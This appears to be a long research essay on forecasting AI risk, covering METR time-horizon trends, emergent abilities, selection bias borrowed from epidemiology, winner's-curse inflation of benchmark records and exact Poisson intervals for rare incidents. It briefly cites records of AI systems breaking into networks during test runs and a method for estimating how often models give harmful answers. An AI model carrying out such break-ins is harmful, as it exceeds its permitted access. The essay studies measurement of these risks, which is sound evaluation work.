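Epoch AI examined the kink more directly in April 2026. It took four measures of capability and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Here again, curves that fit similarly well give very different forecasts, because an accelerating curve keeps getting steeper while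 the line for reasoning models continues at a constant pace.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and to October 2024 on METR's measure. Lewis suggests that the tests themselves could have produced both accelerations. METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the longer ones may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Steady improvement would then look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks. Epoch's index added many new mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks at about the same time, which may have had a similar effect. Lewis considers the evidence for this far from conclusive, but the possibility makes the agreement between the two measures weaker evidence that progress sped up.

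### Sudden jumps from steady progress

Even when forecasters know the curve of the underlying skill, the outcome they care about may follow a different one. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is p²⁰, which is 1.2% when p is 80%, 12% at 90%, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%.

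If an agent's failure rate per step starts at 20% and halves every six months, its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 1% to 12% in six months, 36% in a year and 60% in 18 months. An evaluator who tried the task 20 times at the start would have had a 79% chance of seeing no successes. Real agents sometimes notice and repair mistakes, so they succeed more often than this calculation implies, but on long tasks a small gain in reliability per step still greatly increases the chance of success.

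*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. On an arithmetic test, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring produced many of these jumps. An answer several digits long counts as right only if every digit is right, so accuracy behaves like p²⁰ in the example. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities the paper examined on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both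 all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt.

The choice of metric explains many jumps but apparently not all of them. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until text prediction reached a certain level, even with smooth scoring.

An all-or-nothing metric is often the right one for forecasting danger. An attempt to break into a network either works or fails, and partial credit for completing 18 of 20 steps doesn't measure harm to the victim. But partial credit gives an evaluator something to extrapolate while the success rate is still near zero. In the example, a rise in the per-step success rate from 80% to 90% would be visible in a few hundred scored steps, while complete successes were still rare. Signals inside a model may also change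 before its test results do.

### From a benchmark trend to a date for danger

The argument that a benchmark trend forecasts danger has five premises:

1. Evaluators have measured the models' scores accurately.
2. Forecasters can tell which curve the scores lie on.
3. The causes of past growth will continue.
4. The scores track what the models can do outside the test.
5. A model with a certain score would be dangerous without further safeguards.

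METR's data do not show which curve the points lie on, and people who follow the field disagree about whether the causes of growth will last. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from about 3.5 months back to seven in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to rapid increases in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It argued that these increases could not continue once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The evidence from Anthropic in November suggests the opposite. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

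The weakest premise is that scores track real capability. When METR repeated its analysis on video-understanding tasks, the time a task takes humans hardly predicted whether AI systems could do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work that found human time equally weak as a predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in other fields. Newsroom America reports that, on the judgement tasks in METR's November update, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

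In November, Naam (2026) estimated the size of this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam used figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents affect the company's own research, and from Google's documentation of Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compared these with METR time horizons estimated from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had extrapolated.

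Agents' success rates at OpenAI nevertheless rose fast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to these two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

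The two bands make it plausible that Naam and METR are both right, at different levels of reliability. This evidence is limited, because there are only two bands and the 80% figures extrapolate far below the shortest tasks in either. METR's own results showed a hint of the same split earlier in the year. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that after OpenAI's o3 model, the 80% horizons seemed to return to their older, slower trend, while the 50% horizons did not.

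One of the three objections Naam records to the comparison is that Epoch's index may be the wrong starting measure. This objection has some merit, because converting index scores into time horizons adds an extrapolation. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR distrusts even its direct measurements.

Anthropic has published no comparable data and may be far ahead, which could explain part of the gap for the best models of September. Such a lead could not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's models with estimates for the same models.

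The remaining objection is that people at work sometimes give an agent a task nobody could finish, whereas evaluators try to remove such tasks from benchmarks. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a model needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than a fifth are impossible, no model has an 80% horizon at all. The 50% horizon is less sensitive, since a model needs to complete only 62.5% of the other tasks to reach 50% overall when a fifth are impossible. Comparisons at 80% are therefore a weaker guide to ability than they seem unless somebody has counted the impossible tasks.

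How much the gap matters for danger depends on whether it is constant. A constant factor of 33, or five doublings, would only push the forecast date back by about 22 months at a doubling time of 131 days. If the gap widens every month, as Naam believes, the benchmark trend also has the wrong slope.

The reliability an AI needs also differs from one danger to another. If each attempt to break into a network has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting in, and an exploit shows immediately whether it has worked. That immediate feedback makes hacking more like METR's automatically scored tasks than like OpenAI's everyday research. Naam's figures are better evidence about how soon AI will run a research programme unaided than about how soon it will break into networks.

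Lewis raises a more basic problem, which would remain even if every benchmark ranked models correctly. On METR's suite, the time horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points added to the share of tasks solved, so the same results look like steady progress when plotted as scores and explosive growth when plotted as hours. After METR's March correction, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. If hours measured capability, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible.

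Whether AI capability is growing exponentially therefore depends on the scale used to measure it. A forecaster can avoid choosing a scale by asking when a model will be able to do a specific task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network unaided, because that date is the same on any scale. To forecast the date from a benchmark, the forecaster still has to find out which score corresponds to success at the real task.

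### A forecast that was too cautious

Cotra's January 2026 forecast was too low, even though doubts about validity might seem to be a reason to expect less than the trend predicts. The forecast gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra guessed that it would be over 100 hours, two and a half times the 80th percentile of the original forecast. From about five hours in mid-January, the time horizon would have to double every five months to reach 24 hours by December, and every 2.7 months to reach 100 hours.

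METR's 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6 was only half the January median, but ten months remained. Cotra noted that AI agents had already completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Cotra also doubted that METR could build enough new tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year.

Much of the error came from extrapolating the average pace since 2019. Two weeks later, METR published doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. From the same starting point, the first gives 32 hours at the end of the year and the second gives 76. An ordinary exponential fitted to recent models would have come much closer to the revised forecast, although in January there were so few of these models that they were a weak basis for the fit.

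Cotra also described how growth could become faster than exponential. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a project lasting months usually breaks into pieces that take days or weeks. If agents can complete 80-hour pieces reliably, and other agents can plan and coordinate the work, the length of the whole project might no longer be much of an obstacle. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. None of the horizons measured by then was long enough to test the idea.

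Forecasters have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached less than a third of that. Always adjusting forecasts in the same direction would have made one of these two errors worse.

### Averaging over the curves

Forecasters who cannot choose a curve can give each one a weight and average the forecasts. They should average the probabilities of crossing a threshold by a given date. Averaging horizons works badly because one curve can dominate the mean. With equal weights on the four curves fitted to the six points, the mean horizon after 24 months is about 1,900 hours, and the accelerating curve alone accounts for 95% of it. Averaging dates is impossible when some curves never reach the threshold.

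For a threshold of 100 hours, the accelerating curve crosses after 12 months, the exponential crosses after 19, and the two S-curves never cross. If the four curves are weighted equally and the uncertainty within each is ignored, the chance of crossing is 25% within about a year and 50% within two. The main benefit of averaging is that it corrects the overconfidence of relying on one curve. A forecaster who used only the exponential would have planned for 19 months and overlooked the possibility that the threshold would be crossed much sooner or never.

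The 50% is the combined weight of the two curves that cross. Someone who gives the S-curves a combined weight of a quarter instead of half gets 75% from the same data. Since the six points hardly favour one curve over another, these weights come almost entirely from the prior. A forecaster can defend them with arguments about causes, such as limits on computing power or the automation of research, but not with the fit.

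Averaging also leaves out any curve that nobody thought to include. A 2023 average of smooth curves would have given no weight to the kind of break that Epoch AI later found with reasoning models. Averaging doesn't correct an error that all the curves share, either. If horizons on a benchmark are 33 times as long as in real work, every curve and their average start five doublings too high.

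## Why the first data points exaggerate

People often look at data because something striking has happened, such as a cluster of incidents or a model that beats every earlier score. The resulting selection bias usually makes early rates and growth look higher than they are. The regressions and curve comparisons above don't correct for it because they treat the data points as an ordinary sample, and ordinary 95% intervals don't allow for it either.

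### Outbreaks that happened to take off

A new infection can die out after a few cases even when each patient infects more than one other person on average. Epidemiologists rarely estimate the growth rate of an outbreak that ended after three cases. The outbreaks they do study tend to have spread unusually fast at the start, because a fast start makes an outbreak less likely to die out.

The bias is easy to calculate if the number of people each patient infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Let R be the mean of that distribution and q the probability that an outbreak starting from one patient dies out. If the first patient infects k people, the outbreak dies out only if all k new chains do, which has probability qᵏ. Averaging over k gives

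q = Σ P(k) qᵏ = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 1.5, the solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.42. An outbreak whose first patient infected k people survives with probability 1 − qᵏ, so among surviving outbreaks the average of k is

Σ k P(k)(1 − qᵏ) / (1 − q) = (R − Rq²) / (1 − q) = R(1 + q)

When each patient infects 1.5 people on average (R = 1.5), the first patient in an outbreak that survives infects 2.1 on average. Estimating R from that patient gives a proportional overestimate equal to the chance that an outbreak dies out, so the overestimate is largest for infections that barely spread.

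| True R | Chance of extinction, q | Average first generation if the outbreak survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 3.2 |

After one generation, a disease with an R of 1.1 looks almost the same as one with an R of 1.5.

*The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues, 2021) derives the factor 1 + q for a model in which infectiousness varies over the course of an infection, and shows that the factor falls towards 1 as the outbreak grows. In the Poisson example, the overestimate falls from 42% with one current patient to 12% with two and under 1% with five. An analyst can therefore avoid most of this bias by leaving the first few cases out of the fit.

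Ali, Overton and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in simulations, reported in *Deterministic epidemic models overestimate the basic reproduction number of observed outbreaks*. They generated a million large outbreaks with a true R of 1.5, each starting from one case, and fitted the standard epidemic equations to them. The estimates of R were too high on average. When they changed the equations to describe only outbreaks that had not died out, the estimates centred on 1.5.

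The early luck has a lasting effect only on the outbreak's size. Extinct outbreaks add almost nothing to later case numbers, so the average surviving outbreak is 1/(1 − q) times as large as the average over all outbreaks, or 1.7 times for R = 1.5. Someone who corrects the growth rate but projects forward from a single first case will underestimate how many people are infected.

### Unseen cases and unusual groups

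*Effective reproduction numbers are commonly overestimated early in a disease outbreak* (Mercer, Glass and Becker, 2011) lists three other causes of early overestimates: the kind of outbreak that gets studied, mistakes in accounting for imported cases, and outbreaks that begin in groups with high transmission. The 2009 influenza pandemic provided examples of the last two. In Japan, the early growth rate implied an R of 2.0 to 2.6, which *Pros and cons of estimating the reproduction number from early epidemic growth* (Nishiura, Chowell and colleagues, 2010) attributes to an intense first outbreak among school-age children. For New Zealand, *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases* (Roberts and Nishiura, 2011) shows that an earlier study overestimated R because it did not properly account for people infected abroad.

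Software benchmarks may be like the Japanese schools, because AI may be improving faster at coding than at the abilities that matter for some other danger.

Missing the first generations of an outbreak also raises the estimate of R, the average number of people each patient infects. Suppose patients cause half their infections one week after falling ill and half two weeks after, and weekly cases run 8, 16, 32. The 32 new cases are half the infections caused by the 16 patients and half of those caused by the 8, so R is 32/(8 + 4), or about 2.7. If surveillance began in the week with 16 cases, the analyst would attribute all 32 new cases to those 16 patients and get 32/8, or 4.

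Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti (2022), in *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection*, tested a correction for this. They simulated 200 epidemics for each of four values of R between 1.5 and 3, and hid the first two weeks, about two generations. EpiEstim, a widely used estimation method, systematically overestimated R. Better reporting of the later cases did not help, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true one less often. The correction removed most of the bias by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the first observed counts, extending it backwards to fill in the missing cases, and then running EpiEstim as usual.

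Applied to one week of early COVID-19 data, the correction lowered the estimates for all four countries tested, to 3.6 for the United Kingdom, 3.9 for Sweden, 5.2 for Italy and 8.7 for the United States. The American figure is still far above the others. The correction can't remove the effect of changes in reporting, which Brizzi and colleagues mention as a possible remaining bias. When no generations are missing, the correction only adds noise.

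### Twenty kinds of incident

If people watch many kinds of AI incident and pay attention to whichever one spikes, the early data will exaggerate, even if one incident doesn't lead to another.

If 20 unrelated kinds of incident each have a true rate of one per quarter, any one kind has a 1.9% chance of occurring four or more times in a given quarter. Someone who watched only that kind would see such a quarter about once in 13 years. The chance that at least one of the 20 kinds has such a quarter is 1 − 0.981²⁰, or about 32%, and over a year it rises to 78%. In most years, then, somebody could report that a kind of incident had quadrupled although no true rate had changed.

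If a kind of incident that averages one per quarter happens to occur four times in one quarter, the expected number for the next quarter is still one. This is regression to the mean, which happens because an extreme observation is usually partly luck, and the luck does not carry over. If the developer introduces a safeguard after the spike, incidents will fall by 75% on average even if the safeguard does nothing. Comparing the quarters before and after will then make the safeguard look responsible for the whole fall.

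The estimated rate also depends on when the analyst stops counting. An analyst who waits for the third incident and then divides three by the time elapsed will overestimate the rate by 50% on average, because the count always ends at an incident. If the analyst also starts the clock at the first incident, the estimate will average three times the true rate. With ten incidents, the average overestimates are 11% and 25%. Counting over a period fixed in advance avoids both errors.

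### Models that set records

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of tasks, so it also depends partly on luck. When several models are about equally able, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the errors are independent, the higher score of two equally able models is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, and the highest of ten is too high by 1.54.

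*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much the top score was inflated on 14 public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the top two of 173 systems each solved 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. On the other benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

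Developers can increase the excess by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score. The paper also found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were identical and each score had that standard error, the highest score would be over 20 points too high on average.

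Time horizons are subject to the same effect because, as Nguyen and Fithian emphasize, they are statistical estimates, not direct measurements. On METR's suite, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a score increase of roughly six percentage points, so a score 0.9 points too high would make the horizon about 11% too long, and a score 3.86 points too high would make it about 56% too long.

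If every record were too high by the same factor, the measured growth rate would still be correct. But the excess grows if more models compete for each record or if the measurements become noisier. For example, if each measured horizon has an error of half a doubling, the best of two equal models will appear 0.28 doublings too high on average, and the best of ten 0.77 too high. If the number of competitors rose from two to ten over 15 months, a true doubling time of four months would look like 3.5 months.

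Claims that progress has sped up go through a similar filter if people notice only the statistically significant ones. If the true speed-up is one standard error, the estimates that pass the usual test average 2.5 standard errors. If it is 2.8 standard errors, they average about 3.2, an exaggeration of 13%. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the relative exaggeration grows as a study's power, its chance of detecting the effect, falls. It also proves that when power is below 50%, the usual interval around an estimate that passes the test contains the true value less often than it should. A forecaster with six models usually has less than 50% power. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) explains that the exaggeration comes from selective attention and not from the tests, so dropping significance tests would not by itself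 solve the problem.

### Remedies and their costs

Fixing the question in advance is the simplest remedy. Before the quarter begins, the analyst writes down which kinds of incident to count, over what period, and how many would count as a rise. With 20 kinds, the threshold must be six incidents instead of four to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Raising it lowers the chance of detecting a quadrupled rate within a quarter from 57% to 21%. The list also can't include a kind of incident that nobody has thought of.

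An analyst can also leave out the observation that prompted the inquiry and rely on new data. In the example, this means setting aside the quarter with four incidents and looking at the next. The probability of three or more incidents in that quarter would be 8% if the rate were still one and 76% if it had risen to four, so one new quarter is quite informative. The drawback is a three-month delay, during which a fast-growing ability could nearly double.

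Older records can sometimes serve as new data, which avoids waiting for more observations. The rate from Anthropic's search of its past test runs does not have this bias, because it does not include the OpenAI incident that prompted the search. Pooling the two companies' records would bring the bias back unless that incident were left out.

Leaving out a striking model makes an estimate of a growth rate less precise. In the earlier worked example, dropping the last of the six evenly spaced models raises the upper end of the interval for the doubling time from 7.2 months to 12.2.

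Shrinkage keeps all the data and pulls each estimate towards the average of its group:

estimate = group mean + w × (observed value − group mean)

The weight w is V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true rates across the group and N is the variance due to chance. For counts averaging one per quarter, N is 1. If all 20 true rates are identical, V is zero and the estimate for the kind with four incidents is one per quarter. If V is 0.5, w is one third and the estimate is two. If V is 2, the estimate is three.

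An analyst can estimate V by subtracting the average count from the variance of the counts, but with 20 kinds and a true V of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.65. The counts alone therefore hardly determine how far to shrink. The choice of group also matters, because grouping break-ins with minor rule violations would pull the estimated break-in rate towards that of the violations. If one kind really is exceptional, shrinkage will understate it, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to find exceptional dangers.

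Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks in which they knew every model's true ability. In one, resampling, they repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how much higher the winner scored on that set than on the full set. In another, splitting, they picked the winner on half the tasks and scored it on the other half. The table gives the results for the winning model, in percentage points.

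| Correction | Average overestimate that remains | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Splitting the tasks | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Resampling fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |

Splitting removes nearly all the bias but is noisier than resampling. Shrinkage did poorly here, probably because the 173 systems varied so widely that the method attributed little of the leaders' advantage to chance. The best correction lowers the typical error by only about a fifth, because most of the error is ordinary noise that no correction for selection can remove.

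### When a few observations understate the danger

An alarming estimate can still justify action after these remedies have made it smaller, though a developer might use the reduction as an excuse to do nothing. For example, shrinking four incidents to two leaves the estimated rate at twice the group's average. A striking observation is also not always a fluke. Anyone who had dismissed Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as luck would have been poorly prepared for Claude Mythos 5, whose horizon METR could not put an upper limit on.

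Small samples can also be biased in the opposite direction, which is a stronger reason for caution. Harris, Geard and Zachreson (2023), in *Correlation of viral loads in disease transmission could affect early estimates*, simulated outbreaks in which people infected by a small amount of virus tend to pass on a small amount. When an outbreak began with such a person, early estimates of R were too low.

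Outcomes can also vary widely by chance. *Tactics and Strategies for Managing Ebola Outbreaks and the Salience of Immunization* describes a set of 20 simulated Ebola outbreaks that all used the same settings. Four died out and eight exceeded 1,000 cases. Among those that did not die out, the largest was 28 times the size of the smallest. If 40% of outbreaks exceed 1,000 cases, someone who has seen only three has a 22% chance of having seen none that large.

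The problem is much worse for a heavy-tailed process, in which rare, very large values account for much of the average. If 99% of incidents do one unit of harm and 1% do 1,000 units, the average harm is about 11 units. A random sample of ten incidents has a 90% chance of including no large one, which makes its average 1. Otherwise, its average is usually about 101. Averaged over many such samples, the estimate is correct, but a single sample usually gives an estimate that is far too low and occasionally one that is far too high. An observer would need about 300 incidents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one large one.

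Whether the first observations are too high or too low can depend on how someone found them. If one patient in ten infects 15 people and the rest infect nobody, the average number of people each patient infects, R, is 1.5. Three patients picked at random have a 73% chance of infecting nobody, which would suggest that the disease doesn't spread. But if an epidemiologist studies an outbreak because it took off, its first patient must have infected 15 people, ten times the average.

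Both errors can occur in the same AI incident data. Selection exaggerates how often a kind of incident happens, while a heavy tail hides how harmful it is on average, unless severe cases are much more likely to be recorded. Suppose the kind that showed four incidents in a quarter has a true rate of two, and that harm follows the 99-to-1 pattern. There is a 96% chance that none of the four incidents is large, in which case the observed harm is four units a quarter. Correcting only the rate would lower the estimate to two, but the true average is 22. An analyst who corrects for selection therefore also has to consider the heavy tail. This means estimating the probability and size of a large event that has not yet happened from evidence outside the sample, such as similar harms with a longer history.

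## What zero, one or four events say about a rate

A small number of events is compatible with a wide range of true rates, even when nobody selected that number because it was striking. If the events are independent and the rate is constant, statisticians can calculate the range exactly, even when no events have occurred.

### Exact intervals for small counts

If μ is the expected number of events over some exposure, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events as

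P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

A developer with a true rate of two incidents a quarter will have none in 14% of quarters and four or more in another 14%. An observer with data from only one quarter could conclude from zero incidents that the developer had solved the problem, or from four that the problem was getting out of control.

An exact interval leaves out the values of μ that would make the observed count too surprising. For four events, the lower limit is 1.09, because four or more events would have a probability below 2.5% if μ were any smaller. The upper limit is 10.24, because four or fewer events would have a probability below 2.5% if μ were any larger.

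| Events seen | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | no lower limit above zero |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9 |
| 50 | 37 to 66 | 1.8 |

McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists the 95% confidence limits for zero to six events and shows that such intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time. The common shortcut for large counts, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, fails for counts this small. It gives about −1 to 3 for one event and an interval of no width for zero events.

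Dividing the limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. Anthropic's three break-ins give a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 test runs, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.2, provided Anthropic found every break-in in those runs. Four of the six runs involved were against the same company and were not independent, so counting runs instead of incidents would give a falsely precise interval, from 1.6 to 9.3, which is much narrower relative to the rate.

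### When nothing has gone wrong

If a system fails with probability p on each test, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. A one-sided 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. (The table has 3.7 instead of 3 for zero events because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

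After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean up to 30,000 failures over ten million uses. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it would then fail about 10,000 times in ten million uses. A tester would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure in ten million uses.

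The number of tests can also overstate the evidence. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases of language models translating plain English into a modelling language for engineers. From this it derives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate for cases like those tested. Each case paired a prompt with one of four models. If there were 151 prompts, each tried on all four models, and the models tended to fail on the same prompts, the 604 cases would provide little more evidence than 151 independent ones. The limit would then be about 2%.

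Adding up limits for several kinds of failure causes the opposite problem by overstating the total risk. Suppose 1,000 tests check for 20 kinds of failure and find none. The limit for each kind is 0.3%, which adds up to 6% for all 20. But the tests contained no failure of any kind, so the limit for all 20 together is also 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining the rule's results compounds pessimism in this way and can make comparisons between options incoherent.

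Testers also have to decide what to do when a test fails. Suppose a developer will release a system once the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is below 0.3%. This takes 1,000 tests with no failures, about 1,580 with one or about 2,100 with two. If the developer keeps testing after each failure until the total is large enough, the chance of wrongly passing a system can rise above 5%. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 0.3% has a 5.0% chance of passing at 1,000 tests, 7.6% if the developer allows one extension and 9.4% with two.

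*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of when to stop testing. Its method calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. With high confidence, the limit holds throughout testing, so developers can check it as often as they like and stop when it is low enough. The limit doesn't cover kinds of failure that testers have already found, so developers still have to fix those or estimate their rates separately.

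### From one event to four

Suppose a developer records one incident in one quarter and four in the next, with equal exposure. The only evidence about the first quarter's rate is a single incident, which is compatible with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. The earlier example with 20 kinds of incident gave a probability of 1.9% for four or more in a quarter, but that figure doesn't apply here because it assumed a true rate of exactly one.

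The exact test treats the total of five events as fixed. If the rate did not change, each event was equally likely to fall in either quarter, as in five tosses of a fair coin. Of the 32 possible sequences, five have exactly four events in the second quarter and one has all five there. The probability of at least four events in the second quarter under an unchanged rate is therefore 6/32, or about 0.19, which is the one-sided p-value.

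The corresponding interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.4 to nearly 200. The incidents may have become rarer or far more common, so a p-value of 0.19 is not evidence that the rate stayed the same. If the true rate rose from one per quarter to four, this test would reach the usual 5% level only 18% of the time. A fourfold rise is easier to detect with larger counts: the p-value is 0.055 for a rise from two events to eight and 0.018 for a rise from three to twelve.

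The chance that an event falls in a given quarter depends on how much people used the systems in that quarter. If they used them twice as much in the second quarter and the rate per use stayed the same, each event had a two-thirds chance of falling there, and the p-value for one event followed by four rises to 0.46.

With counts this small, whether two rates appear to differ can depend on a convention in the software. In *exactci*, the guide to a statistical package, Fay (2026) compares 2 events in 17,877 with 10 events in 20,000. A standard exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.042, which suggests a real difference, but the usual exact interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.02 to 1.05, which includes equal rates. The results disagree because the test and the interval use different definitions of "at least as extreme". Fay's package pairs each test with an interval that agrees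 with it.

### How much the prior matters

A forecaster who knows something about similar systems can combine that knowledge with the count. The usual prior for a Poisson rate λ is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The probability of x events in exposure t is proportional to λˣ e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

If the prior is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, then after x events in t units of exposure, the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape a + x and rate b + t. The prior therefore works as if the forecaster had already seen a events in b units of exposure, and the new estimate is (a + x)/(b + t). *Confidence Limits in Poisson Statistics of Small Numbers* (Selesnick, 1996) uses the same property to combine repeated counts in physics.

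Two hypothetical forecasters have priors that each count as much as data from 100,000 test runs. One expects 0.5 incidents per 100,000 runs and the other expects 5. The table shows their estimates per 100,000 runs, with 95% intervals, after they learn of either two incidents in 100,000 runs or fifty in 2.5 million, which is the same observed rate.

| Prior estimate | After 2 incidents | After 50 incidents |
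|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 (0.2 to 3.2) | 1.94 (1.4 to 2.5) |
| 5 | 3.5 (1.4 to 6.5) | 2.12 (1.6 to 2.7) |

The forecasters' estimates start a factor of ten apart. They still differ by a factor of 2.8 after two incidents, enough to lead to different decisions about safeguards, but by 9% after fifty.

The prior matters most when no events have occurred. Statisticians have proposed several priors as neutral, including ones that in effect add one event, half an event or no events to the observed count without adding any tests. After 1,000 tests with no failures, these three priors give expected totals of 10,000, 5,000 and zero failures in ten million uses. After 50 failures in 1,000 tests, they give estimated failure rates of 5.1%, 5.05% and 5.0%.

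*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such conflicts that analysts should put what they actually know into the prior. It also warns that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire in a later calculation. This is good advice for a forecaster working alone, but a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose a low prior. A prior is easier to defend when it comes from the record of related cases, and outsiders can check the conclusion if the developer also publishes the count, the exposure and the rule-of-three limit.

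### Learning more from zero failures

The rule of three counts every successful test equally, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, uses this difference. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal nine hundred times and a harmful answer once. Each request therefore has some chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, which the study calls its elicitation probability. Testers can measure this probability for every request in an evaluation, even if trying each request once produces no harmful answers.

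The worst requests matter most, so the method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities. It first converts each probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S be the share of requests that score above a given level. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions log S is close to a straight line at the high end:

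log S = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extended it to rarer requests. To forecast the worst of 90,000 requests, they read off the score that one request in 90,000 should exceed and converted it back to a probability.

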